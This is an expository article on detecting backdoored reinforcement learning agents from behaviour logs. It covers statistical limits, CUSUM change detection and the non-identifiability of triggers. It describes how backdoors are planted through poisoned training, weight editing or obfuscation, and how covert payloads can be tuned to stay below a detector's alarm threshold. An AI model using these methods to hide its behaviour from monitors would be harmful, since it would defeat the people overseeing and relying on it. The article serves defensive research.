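# Detecting backdoored reinforcement learning agents from their observed behaviour alone

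## Backdoored policies and what an outside observer records

A backdoored reinforcement learning agent is a trained decision-making program that behaves normally until a particular condition appears, then switches to behaviour that an attacker chose. The condition is called the *trigger*, and the attacker's chosen behaviour is called the *payload*. An *activation* is an occasion when the trigger appears and the payload runs. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". The attacker usually plants the backdoor by tampering with a small share of what the agent learns from during training, then lets somebody else use the agent.

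Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoored policy. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that trojans stay dormant in normal tests and activate only when their trigger appears. The report sums up a research programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. The programme's detection methods mostly examine the model itself, but many people who depend on an agent have only a record of what it did. How much they can establish from that record alone is a separate and harder problem.

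### Agents, policies and trajectories

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives some information about its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*, that measures how well things are going. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the *return*, the sum of its rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, defines a *state* as a complete description of the world and an *observation* as a partial description of a state.

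A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each available action and draws one at random, written aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), where π is the policy and aₜ and sₜ are the action and state at step t. Many policies also have memory, so their actions also depend on what the agent encountered earlier. One run is an *episode*, and its sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), is a *trajectory*.

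In an invented example, a warehouse robot carries goods from the shelves to the packing area. Its observations are camera images and its own position, its actions are turns and changes of speed, its reward goes up with prompt deliveries, and one episode is one shift. At a certain junction it normally turns left on 10% of its passes, but an attacker has trained it to turn left on 60% of passes when a small yellow patch appears in the camera image. The setting is realistic enough, since *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes a learned policy that relieves congestion in a simulated warehouse by setting the order of priority among robots. Because the robot also turns left in ordinary operation, a single left turn does not prove that it has a backdoor.

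The probability of a whole trajectory under a policy π is

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ)

where ρ₀ gives the chances of the various starting states and P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) describes how the world responds to an action. The policy enters only through the last factor, and only for states that came up. If no yellow patch appeared all month, the month's log has no term in it for what the robot does when it sees one.

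### What makes a policy backdoored

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give a definition in two lines. Write x for an input to the policy and f(x) for the same input with the trigger added. Then

π_backdoored(· | x) ≈ π_clean(· | x)

π_backdoored(· | f(x)) ≈ π_target(· | f(x))

A backdoored policy is close to a clean policy without the trigger and close to the attacker's policy with it. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the backdoored policy equals a well-trained "winning" policy without the trigger and a "failing" policy with it. An exact match with the winning policy would leave no clue to the backdoor in untriggered behaviour, but an approximate match may leave traces, and Yu and colleagues base their detector on the claim that training does leave them. "Failing" is also unnecessarily narrow, since an attacker may want the robot in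 the left-hand aisle without wanting it to miss its deliveries.

Both definitions treat the trigger as a feature of the current input. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, had already built an agent that does not fit this. It crossed a small grid towards a destination the user wanted, using a recurrent network, a kind that carries information from one step to the next. A coloured patch appeared at step 12 and was gone at step 13. From then on the agent headed for the attacker's destination instead. Yang and colleagues add that the change in behaviour may come well after the trigger, like symptoms after an incubation period, and that an attacker can train in a second trigger that switches the agent back. A definition wide enough for such cases has to refer to the whole history hₜ of what the agent has received up to step t:

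π_backdoored(· | hₜ) = π_normal(· | hₜ) while hₜ leaves the backdoor off, and π_payload(· | hₜ) while hₜ has switched it on.

This also covers triggers that consist of a rare but ordinary situation, and triggers spread over several steps.

Later authors usually credit Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) with the first backdoor in a deep reinforcement learning agent, in *TrojDRL*. Yang and colleagues posted their paper a month earlier and also believed they were first, so priority is best shared, though others built on *TrojDRL*. Kiourti and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games and stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the screen in a few of the training frames. In half of the stamped frames, they forced the action they wanted the agent to learn and set the reward to +1. In the other half, they forced a different action and set the reward to −1. Rewarding every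 action would only have taught the agent that frames with a patch are good to be in. In a weaker form of the attack, they left the agent's actions alone and changed only the screen and the reward.

Stamping the patch on 20,000 of 80 million frames, or 0.025%, was enough to produce agents that chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In the game Breakout, with the patch on screen, a normally trained agent lasted 723 frames on average before losing a life, while an agent with the stronger backdoor lasted 24. Without the patch, the normal agent lasted 613 frames and the backdoored one 660. Both results varied by several hundred frames from run to run, so an observer who saw only untriggered play would have had no reason to prefer either agent.

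Kiourti and colleagues also require that the patch not disturb a normally trained agent. Otherwise the "trigger" is just something that confuses agents in general. But Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up trigger-like weaknesses from their training data without any attacker, so a policy that misbehaves when a trigger appears has not always been sabotaged.

### Four levels of access

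An investigator's findings depend first on what they can access. At minimum, they have the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's states and actions. For example, the robot's owner knows that at 10:42 the robot was at the junction and turned left. A *trajectory-only detector* uses only this record, without querying the agent or reading its action probabilities or its network.

A more detailed log also contains the probabilities from which the agent drew its actions. Knowing that a robot turned left with probability 0.6 is much more informative than knowing only that it turned left, if the usual probability is 0.1. Developers can record these probabilities routinely. According to Ray's *Key concepts*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, an episode record can hold observations, actions, rewards, the agent's memory states and the log-probabilities of its actions.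 Vendors are not obliged to share the memory states or log-probabilities. The detector in *BehaviorGuard* needs the action probabilities because at every step it compares each action's probability with the average from clean runs.

*Query access* means being able to choose the agent's inputs or situation and watch how it responds. For example, the owner can hold up a yellow patch and see what the agent does. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses query access to run a suspect agent repeatedly, searching for a sequence of opponent's moves that makes the agent's return collapse. Guo and Huang's defender also has query access, at least in part. The defender cannot see the agent's parameters but can run the agent in a clean environment to collect normal behaviour, which someone with only a file of past shifts cannot do.

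*Internal access* is the ability to read the agent's weights, its activations (the numbers passing through the network as it runs) or its estimates of how valuable a state is. Reese and colleagues describe two main strategies, neither of which can start from a log: analysing the weights for statistical anomalies and working backward to reconstruct a trigger.

The usual terms white-box, grey-box and black-box don't fit this scale well. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use "black-box" for an evaluator who can query a model and see its outputs, and count access to log-probabilities as grey-box. Someone with only a trajectory has less than black-box access on their scale. They also rank probabilities above queries, the reverse of the order here. Neither order is strict, because an investigator who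 can restage the same situation a hundred times can estimate the probabilities by counting, and exact probabilities in an old log don't let an investigator choose the situation.

People who pay for an agent may have little information about it, partly because of how they buy it. Reese and colleagues note that many organisations take models from outside vendors or public repositories with little or no view of the training. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a market in mobile networks, where operators obtain trained control programs from third parties as frozen proprietary binaries that they can neither inspect nor retrain. Those operators can at least try the program in a test cell. A customer who leases a robot fleet, with the policy running on the vendor's sealed controller, may get only a daily file of positions and turns.

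An outside observer can also lose access to a policy over time. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) write that people investigating a failure most often have the system's logs and traces but not the model's weights or training data. They also warn that providers update models without announcing it. An investigator who queries the agent a week after an accident may be testing a different policy from the one that caused it, in which case the log is the only remaining evidence of the original policy's behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that, for the most advanced general-purpose systems, outside access of any depth still depends on the developer's discretion.

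### Which state is in the log

So far "the state" has had one meaning, but in a real log it can refer to either the environment's state or the agent's observation. OpenAI warns that the field's notation often uses the symbol for the state where the agent actually acts on an observation. This is harmless for most purposes, but here the difference can determine whether the evidence includes the trigger at all.

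Uddin and colleagues write the problem out. Let sₜ be the true state and f the attacker's trigger function, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Then

s†ₜ = sₜ + f(s₀, …, sₜ), aₜ ~ π†(s†ₜ), sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The agent perceives the altered state s†ₜ and acts on it, while the environment transitions from the true state sₜ. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also assumes an attacker who modifies what the agent observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) likewise separates the observed state from the true state, but for agents that nobody has tampered with, and contrasts this setting with a two-player game in which an opponent's moves change the true state.

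If the attacker inserts the yellow patch into the robot's camera feed, a log of true states shows the robot turning left at the usual junction, in the usual traffic, for no visible reason. A log of the robot's observations contains the patch, but perhaps only as a few dozen pixels among millions that nobody thought to examine. If the attacker instead glues a yellow sticker to a shelf, the sticker is part of the true state. But no warehouse records the complete state of the world, and a log of positions, speeds and loads omits the sticker too.

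Real robots complicate this further because they have several senses. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports attacks with printed triggers on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and starts from the fact that an attacker can manipulate only part of what the robot senses. If an operator logs only the channels the attacker left untouched, the log will contain the payload but not the trigger. In what Guo and Huang call "adversary-agent" attacks, by contrast, the trigger is a series of moves by another player, so any log that includes those moves will contain it.

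### Three questions, and how to score the answers

Asking whether an agent is backdoored combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the agent carries a backdoor that has not fired, whether a backdoor is firing now, and what the trigger is, or the mechanism inside the agent that responds to it. Kiourti and colleagues similarly asked the defender to detect a trojan in a trained model, identify its trigger and then mitigate it. The second question became prominent with detectors meant to run alongside a working agent.

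Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If the robot's share of left turns jumps from 10% to 60% on Tuesday, its owner has good reason to think something is wrong that day but doesn't know what triggered the change. A fault in the traffic system could cause the same jump. If the share stays at 10% all month, the robot may be clean, or it may be backdoored and not have encountered the patch that month.

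Detectors usually output a score, and someone chooses the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the robot passes the junction ten times per shift, the score is the number of left turns, the turns are independent, and the patch is present on every pass in a triggered shift. The owner knows the normal left-turn rate of 10% from *benign reference data*, earlier trajectories believed to contain no activation. With an alarm at three or more left turns, the *detection rate* (the share of triggered shifts flagged) is 98.8%, and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of normal shifts flagged) is 7.0%. Raising the threshold to four lowers the detection rate to 94.5% and the false-alarm rate to 1.3%.

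*AUROC*, also written AUC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered shift scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the same robot, backdoor and scoring method, AUROC is about 0.995 for ten-pass shifts but only 0.75 for a single pass. An AUROC therefore means little unless the reader knows what the detector scored. Published detectors variously score whole agents, whole trajectories or single steps.

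A detector with a high AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be practical. If the patch appears in one shift out of a thousand, an alarm set at three left turns will almost certainly catch that shift, but it will also send the owner to inspect a healthy robot about seventy times. Setting the alarm at four left turns reduces the false alarms to about thirteen.

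## How much a behaviour log can reveal: the statistical limits

A log can fail to expose a backdoor because the trigger never appeared, or because the payload looked too much like ordinary behaviour. In both cases, probability theory limits how well any possible detector can perform.

### Dormant backdoors

Suppose a clean policy and a backdoored policy choose their actions in exactly the same way until the trigger appears, which happens with probability p in each episode. An observer has a log of n independent episodes and wants to know which policy produced it.

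The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. To bound it here, imagine running both policies side by side with the same random draws, so that they start in the same states, meet the same traffic and roll the same dice for their actions. As long as the trigger stays away, the two logs match entry for entry. They can differ only if the trigger appears in at least one episode, and the chance that it appears in none is (1 − p)ⁿ. So

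total variation distance ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the observer starts out thinking the two policies equally likely, the best possible test is right with probability ½ plus half the total variation distance. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1 − ½(1 − p)ⁿ. A "test" here means any procedure at all, including one that uses unlimited computing power and full knowledge of both policies and the trigger. (Cryptographic undetectability, by contrast, holds only against observers with limited computing power.)

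Suppose the trigger appears in one episode in 10,000. After 1,000 episodes, no test can be right more than 54.8% of the time. After 20,000 episodes, that limit rises to 93.2%, because there is still a 13.5% chance that the trigger has never appeared. If an episode is one shift and the warehouse robot works three shifts a day, 20,000 episodes take eighteen years. A fleet of a hundred robots with the same policy would complete them in ten weeks, but robots that share a warehouse tend to meet the same yellow patch on the same day, so their episodes provide less evidence than the same number of independent episodes.

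These ceilings are also optimistic, because they assume that every activation is unmistakable. In the junction example, each pass counts as an episode, and the patch raises the chance of a left turn from 10% to 60%, as before. In 20,000 passes the robot meets the patch about twice, which adds an average of one left turn to the usual 2,000. The standard deviation of that total is about 42. If the log doesn't record the patch, the best possible test is right about 50.5% of the time. If the log marks the passes with a patch and the observer knows that patches matter, the best test is right about 77% of the time.

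If anyone would recognise an activation on sight, 20,000 episodes without one rule out, with 95% confidence, any backdoor that fires more often than about once in 6,700 episodes. But this applies only to the conditions under which the log was recorded. An attacker whose trigger is a yellow sticker on a warehouse shelf can wait to place it until the owner has tested and accepted the robot. Then p = 0 during testing, the distance is 0 for every n, and no test can do better than guessing. An owner who thought there was a 5% chance of a backdoor before the tests should still think so after a million of them.

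### Small differences without the trigger

The argument holds only if the two policies are identical when the trigger is absent. An explicit "if trigger, then use the other policy" rule meets this condition because it leaves the normal policy untouched. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) also describes a line of attacks, beginning with the one Bharti and colleagues studied, in which the backdoored policy is identical to the original in every situation the agent can reach without interference. Poisoned training does not guarantee that the policies will match when the trigger is absent.

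Suppose that training has left the backdoored robot turning left on 11% of ordinary passes, where a clean one would do so on 10%. The standard measure of such a gap is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

which is the average evidence that one observation from P provides against Q. For independent observations it simply adds up. Here it is about 0.0005 per pass. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, give a textbook inequality that connects divergence to error rates. If a test wrongly accuses a clean policy with probability α and misses a backdoored one with probability β, then

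α ln [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln [(1 − α) / β] ≤ n × D(clean‖backdoored)

For error rates of 5% each, the left side is 2.65, so any test needs at least about 5,000 passes. Counting left turns achieves these rates with about 10,000 passes, or a thousand shifts of ten passes each. If the gap were a tenth of a percentage point, it would take about a hundred times as many passes.

If the backdoored robot turns left on 11% of ordinary passes and a clean robot would do so on 10%, every ordinary pass provides some evidence, and the observer no longer has to wait for the trigger. But 11% is suspicious only to an observer who knows the clean rate. Earlier logs of the same robot don't help, since they contain the same 11%. The observer needs a clean policy for comparison, and even two clean training runs rarely produce identical policies. The backdoor's effect has to stand out from the differences among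 clean policies, and more data from one suspect robot doesn't reduce those differences. Yu and colleagues claim that backdoor training leaves detectable drift, but only experiments can show whether the drift is large enough to stand out.

### Detecting an activation as it happens

When a payload starts running, the agent's actions shift from one distribution to another at a moment unknown to the observer, who has to notice the change quickly without raising frequent false alarms. Statisticians call this problem *sequential change detection*. Lorden (1971) gave it its classic form in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, with factory quality control in mind.

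An action's *likelihood ratio* measures the evidence it provides. It is the probability that the payload would produce the action divided by the probability that the normal policy would. If the payload turns left on 90% of passes and the normal policy on 10%, a left turn has a ratio of 9 and any other move a ratio of 1/9. The ratios multiply across actions, so their logarithms add. Using natural logarithms, a left turn adds about 2.2 to the total and any other move subtracts about 2.2.

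The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum") keeps a running score of these values and never lets it fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln [π_payload(aₜ | hₜ) / π_normal(aₜ | hₜ)])

The detector raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold. W cannot fall below zero, because otherwise months of normal driving would make it so negative that the payload could run for a long time before anyone noticed. In this example, W goes up by one for each left turn and down by one for any other move. With a threshold of four, a normal robot causes a false alarm about once in 9,200 passes, and a triggered one sets off the alarm after 4.8 passes on average.

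More generally, if γ is the average time between false alarms, then

detection delay ≈ ln γ / D(payload‖normal)

The threshold has to be around ln γ, because innocent behaviour produces a likelihood ratio as large as γ with probability of at most 1/γ. Once the payload starts, the score climbs by D per step on average. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, set out the theory behind the formula. Lorden judged a rule by its worst average delay, over every moment at which the change might come and every history before it, and showed that the best achievable delay approaches ln γ / D as false alarms become rare. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard. When the change is small, Ramtin and colleagues use a finer pair of approximations, with h for the threshold:

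γ ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / D(normal‖payload)

delay ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / D(payload‖normal)

For the robot, with one false alarm per 10,000 passes, the two methods give these delays:

| Left-turn rate once triggered | Divergence per pass | Delay by ln γ / D | Delay by the finer formulas | Extra left turns before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.76 | 5 passes | 5 passes | 4 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
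| 15% | 0.012 | 750 | 310 | 15 |
| 10.42% | 0.0001 | 95,000 | 4,600 | 20 |

A shift to 90% takes only a handful of passes to detect, while a shift to 15% takes hundreds. The simple formula works well for large changes but overestimates the delay for small ones. In the bottom row, it gives a delay nine times longer than the time to a false alarm, which makes no sense because even a normal robot would have set off the alarm by then.

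All these figures overstate how well an observer can do, partly because they apply to a payload that keeps running. A payload that lasts three passes cannot raise the count from zero to four, however blatant it is. Detection with a delay of five steps comes too late to prevent damage done in a single step.

They also assume that the observer knows the payload's distribution, but in practice the owner doesn't know what the attacker wants. One remedy is to tune CUSUM to the weakest payload worth catching. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) develops this idea for families of possible distributions before and after the change, and puts an upper limit on the extra delay. If the owner tunes the rule to a 15% left-turn rate and the real payload turns left 90% of the time, detection takes about a dozen passes instead of the five a perfectly tuned rule would need, which is a modest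 extra delay. But the same rule would never detect a payload that made the robot turn left *less* often, or one that acted at another junction.

A more flexible remedy is to estimate the new distribution from the data during monitoring. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) traces one such method, the generalized likelihood-ratio scheme, to Lai's *Information bounds and quick detection of parameter changes in stochastic systems* (1998). Lai also extended the theory well beyond the simple models of earlier work, which is important for agents because their successive states and actions are seldom independent.

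### Payloads tuned to the alarm

The bottom row of the table matters because an attacker who knows how often the defender tolerates false alarms can choose the size of the change to suit. Against a fixed change, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only a constant to the detection delay. But if the attacker shrinks the change as γ grows, keeping γ × D roughly constant, the delay grows in proportion to γ. Ramtin and colleagues call such an attacker covert. A real attack then takes about as long to detect as a false alarm takes to occur, which makes the alarm nearly useless.

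A covert payload that raises the robot's left-turn rate from 10% to 10.42% produces about 20 extra left turns before the alarm goes off. If the owner makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, the attacker can retune the payload to produce about 200. The number of extra turns grows with the square root of γ, which is a special case of what Ramtin and colleagues prove about total damage.

Their paper is about changes in a stream of independent measurements and doesn't involve an agent or a backdoor. It also assumes that the observer knows both distributions exactly, so a real observer would do worse. Still, the result applies to any payload that an attacker can dilute. Many payloads can't be diluted. For example, an attacker who needs one particular robot in the left-hand aisle this afternoon has no use for an extra 0.42 percentage points.

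### Stealth as an information rate

In a sequential decision problem, what the agent does now affects what it sees next, so a single left-turn rate is too simple a summary. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, extend the idea of stealth to this setting. They study an adversary who intercepts the action a chosen by a clean policy and replaces it with another, so the attack is not a backdoor in the policy itself. The victim observes the states and its own intended actions, but not the replacements. It also has the normal transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a). Under attack, the states appear to follow different probabilities, P_attack(s′ | s, a).

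Earlier work usually called an attack stealthy if each altered signal stayed close to the original. Russo and Proutiere object that closeness guarantees nothing, since a small change can be glaring in a system with little noise. They use the information rate instead:

I = average of D(P_attack(· | s, a) ‖ P(· | s, a))

with the average taken over the states and actions that occur during the attack. An attack is ε-stealthy if I ≤ ε. The definition has a direct practical meaning, because Lai's bound says that the delay is at least about ln γ / I when false alarms are rare. At a rate of 0.21 per step and one false alarm per 10,000 steps, that is 44 steps.

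Russo and Proutiere tested two attacks on a simulated stockroom that reorders goods under uncertain demand. One could change each order by at most three units, and the other had an information-rate limit of 0.21. They did similar damage, but a CUSUM detector with full knowledge of the attack took about three times as long to detect the second. Random attacks also performed better than deterministic ones, because randomness makes an attack harder to distinguish from ordinary noise. Russo and Proutiere exclude attacks that cause normally impossible transitions, since a single such transition would be conclusive evidence of an attack.

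A backdoor reverses this attack, because the policy changes while the environment responds as usual. In the likelihood ratio for a complete log, the terms for the environment's response therefore cancel, leaving only the policy terms. The corresponding information rate is the average of D(π_payload(· | h) ‖ π_normal(· | h)) over the histories that occur while the payload runs. To use it, an observer needs a good model of the normal policy, whereas Russo and Proutiere's victim needed a good model of the environment. If the normal policy is deterministic and the observer knows it perfectly, the first action that differs from it proves that the policy has changed. A payload can be hard to detect when the normal policy is highly random.

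### Observations that look normal to the agent

Franzmeyer and colleagues consider the extreme case of the information measure, where the divergence is zero. Like Russo and Proutiere's adversary, theirs leaves the policy unchanged, but it falsifies what the agent observes. The agent compares its own history of observations and actions with what it knows of the unattacked environment. An attack is ε-illusory if it reduces the agent's reward as far as possible while keeping the divergence between the normal and attacked histories at or below ε. It is *perfect* if the divergence is zero even though the adversary changes observations.

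An adversary can misreport states to an agent without changing how often the agent sees each one. Consider a one-step task in which the world starts in state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 2/3, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. An adversary who always reports the wrong state cuts the agent's average reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A in two-thirds of the rounds and will eventually notice. If the adversary instead always reports A as B, and reports B as A half the time, the agent sees A in a third of the rounds and B in two-thirds, as it should. This does slightly less damage, leaving an average reward of 1/6, but the agent can't detect it.

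The undetectability of a perfect attack follows from the definition and the hypothesis-testing inequality above, not from the paper's formal theorem. The theorem is that for every environment under such an attack, there is an unattacked, partially observed environment that gives the agent an identical learning problem. An agent with no record of normal conditions therefore cannot tell an attack from an unusual environment that is not under attack.

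Franzmeyer and colleagues ran experiments in four standard simulations, including CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. For a perfect attack, they showed the agent a mirrored version of the true starting state and then a simulated episode that followed correctly from it. They trained a detector on unattacked runs and set it to wrongly flag about 3% of them. It flagged 96% to 100% of runs under a strong conventional attack, but about 3% under the perfect attack, the same rate as with no attack. The harm varied between simulations, with average reward falling from 500 to 30 in CartPole but only from 958 to 679 in Hopper, a one-legged robot.

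Trained ε-illusory attacks triggered the detector in 0% to 4% of runs and often did more damage than the perfect ones. This result is weaker evidence, because the researchers tuned these attacks to that detector's sensitivity. Divergence also adds up over episodes. With ε = 0.01 per episode, the inequality no longer rules out a test with 5% error rates after about 265 episodes, and only a divergence of zero remains undetectable over any number of episodes.

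Ten graduate-level students watched short clips of CartPole and a swinging pendulum and marked those that looked different from an introductory video. They marked 34% of the normal clips, 32% of those under ε-illusory attacks and over 80% of those under conventional attacks. The illusory attacks were much harder to spot than the conventional ones, but with ten people and CartPole clips of only ten frames, the study is too limited to show that people can't spot them.

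An outside observer may be better able than the agent to detect a backdoor, because the guarantee covers only what the agent perceives. A log of true states would show the pole falling over, so the result does not prove that backdoors are undetectable from every kind of log.

### Formal stealth constraints for a backdoor

Wei and colleagues study a real backdoor, unlike the attacks on actions and observations. The attacker publishes a policy, and a victim adopts it because it performs well. Later the attacker activates the trigger, a slight interference with how the environment responds, such as putting a motor a little out of step. The attacker designs the policy and the trigger together, so that the policy is good in the normal environment and fragile in the disturbed one. The trigger has a small memory and can work from incomplete observations of the system.

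Wei and colleagues call the backdoor stealthy if it meets two conditions:

- At every step, |P_triggered(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ d for all s, a and s′, where d is small.
- Without the trigger, the policy earns at least (1 − ε) times the best possible return.

One experiment used a robot in a six-by-six grid with rewards to collect and traps to avoid. The robot normally moves as intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. The trigger could remove the slipping or raise it to 30% on each side. With ε = 0.2, the policy was worth 13.49 to its owner without the trigger and 1.27 with it.

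The second condition concerns the policy's return. An owner who checks only the robot's results will be satisfied, but two policies can earn the same return with different moves, and an observer with a log of a trusted policy's moves might tell them apart. With ε = 0, however, the published policy is optimal, and an honest developer might have produced it. The trigger still cut its value to 7.67. In that case the harm comes from disturbing the environment, and the policy itself may have no flaw to detect.

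The published policy still chooses its actions by the same rule after the trigger, so a detector that checks only whether each action fits the state will find nothing. The evidence is in how the robot moves after choosing an action, which is what the victim in Russo and Proutiere's work monitors. Wei and colleagues argue that with a small d and limited data, a statistical test cannot tell the disturbed movement from the normal kind, but they did not run a detector to check. In their own example, raising the slip to 30% on each side cuts the chance of moving as intended from 80% to 40%, a change of 0.4, although they give d as 0.2. If the attacker kept the slip at that level, an observer who knew both slip rates and accepted one false alarm per 10,000 steps would need only about 24 steps to notice.

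## Why behaviour does not identify a hidden trigger or mechanism

Suppose the warehouse robot clearly misbehaves, for example by driving into a closed aisle, and the log shows everything it perceived at the time. That one activation can still be consistent with hundreds of possible triggers. Even with an endless log, several different mechanisms inside the robot can explain its behaviour equally well.

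### Candidate triggers after one activation

The robot's situation can be described by yes-or-no features, such as whether it is at the junction, whether a yellow patch is in view, and whether it is carrying a load. Suppose the trigger is a *conjunction*, a set of features that must all be present at once. If k features were present when the payload ran, any non-empty subset of them could be the trigger, which gives 2ᵏ − 1 candidates, or 1,023 for k = 10.

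Steps at which the robot behaved normally shorten the list of candidate triggers. If a normal step had all ten features except the patch, then no conjunction of the other nine can be the trigger. This eliminates 2⁹ − 1 = 511 candidates and leaves 512, all of which include the patch. Most normal steps eliminate far fewer. A step with five of the ten features eliminates at most 31.

No amount of normal driving can rule out some false candidates. Suppose the real trigger is the patch together with the junction. The candidate "patch, junction and heavy load" contains the real trigger, so the payload runs whenever all three features are present, and no normal step can contradict the candidate. Of the 2⁸ = 256 conjunctions that contain both the patch and the junction, 255 are wrong.

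Only further activations can eliminate the false candidate triggers, by occurring when some of the incidental features are absent. If each of the eight incidental features is present half the time, independently of the others, seven more activations have a 94% chance of isolating the true trigger. Each activation puts a robot in a closed aisle, so the owner may not want to wait for seven more.

The count also leaves out triggers that require something to be absent. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, gave an agent for the Atari game Breakout a backdoor that fires when one tile is missing from the wall. If ten features were present and ten absent, and the trigger can depend on either kind, the number of candidates rises to 1,048,575. The trigger may also have appeared at an earlier step, as it did for Yang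 and colleagues' grid agent. Ten features at each of the last twelve steps make 120 features and about 10³⁶ conjunctions.

A trigger can be any rule over the features, not only a conjunction of them. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 situations, and a rule can activate the backdoor in any subset of them. If a log covers 100 of these situations, 2⁹²⁴ rules still fit it perfectly. An investigator can narrow these down only by making assumptions about triggers, for example that simple ones are more likely.

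### Different mechanisms, identical logs

Now suppose the owner somehow learns that the yellow patch is the trigger. Three robots could all turn left on 60% of passes with the patch and 10% without it:

- One has a network whose weights absorbed the backdoor during poisoned training.
- One has a recurrent network in which the patch sets a memory cell, and the cell shifts the choice of action.
- One has a clean network and a separate line of code: if patch, use the other policy.

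If the three robots choose each action with the same probability after every history, they also produce every possible trajectory with the same probability. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1 for every log, including logs with many activations. An owner who starts out thinking the three are equally likely will still think so however many logs they see. This is worse than the dormant case, where the total variation distance grows as episodes accumulate.

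An attacker can also build an explicit rule into a network's weights, so "weights" and "rule" are not always distinct mechanisms. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the known result that a neural network can reproduce any Boolean circuit, which lets an attacker write a rule and compile it into weights. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes how to plant a backdoor in a finished policy, without any poisoned training, by editing the weights along a path of neurons. Each layer on the path amplifies the trigger's signal, and the end of the path suppresses every action except the target.

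Inspecting the agent's internals may not reveal a backdoor either. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, start with a hard-coded rule that checks the least significant bits of the input for a password. Anyone who reads the code will find the rule and the password. They then apply *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program while preserving its behaviour, so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. If the rule checks for a digital signature instead of the password, the backdoor becomes undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. But they compare the backdoored network with clean networks that have also been obfuscated, and obfuscation is currently far too slow for practical use.

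A log can still rule out mechanisms that could not have produced the behaviour it records. If an agent repeatedly acts differently on the same observation depending on what it saw earlier, as Yang and colleagues' agent did, it must have some kind of memory, provided the log contains everything the agent received. The log does not show whether that memory is a recurrent network or an ordinary counter. The owner needs to know which it is to repair the robot, because deleting a line of code won't remove a backdoor in the weights.

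### Memory as a combination lock

Memory also makes dormant backdoors much harder to find. Suppose a second robot chooses among four moves at each step, and the first robot runs its payload after seeing a secret sequence of ten moves. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, but the backdoored robot needs only ten memory states to track how many correct moves it has seen so far, from zero to nine. Its behaviour gives no sign of this progress until the last move.

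If the second robot made 1,000 random moves per shift, the sequence would take about 1,050 shifts to appear, which is nearly a year at three shifts a day. Real traffic is far from random, and an attacker can choose a sequence that never occurs in it.

Once the backdoor has activated, the trigger is much easier to find if its ten moves come in an unbroken run just before the payload. They are then the last ten moves in the log, and the owner only has to work out how many of the recent moves matter. But a lock can also ignore irrelevant moves between those ten, in which case there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them from the last hundred.

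The argument goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, which considered what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. No finite experiment can identify the machine without a limit on how many internal states it has. For example, a test of a million inputs cannot distinguish a machine from one that behaves identically until it receives a specific sequence of more than a million inputs.

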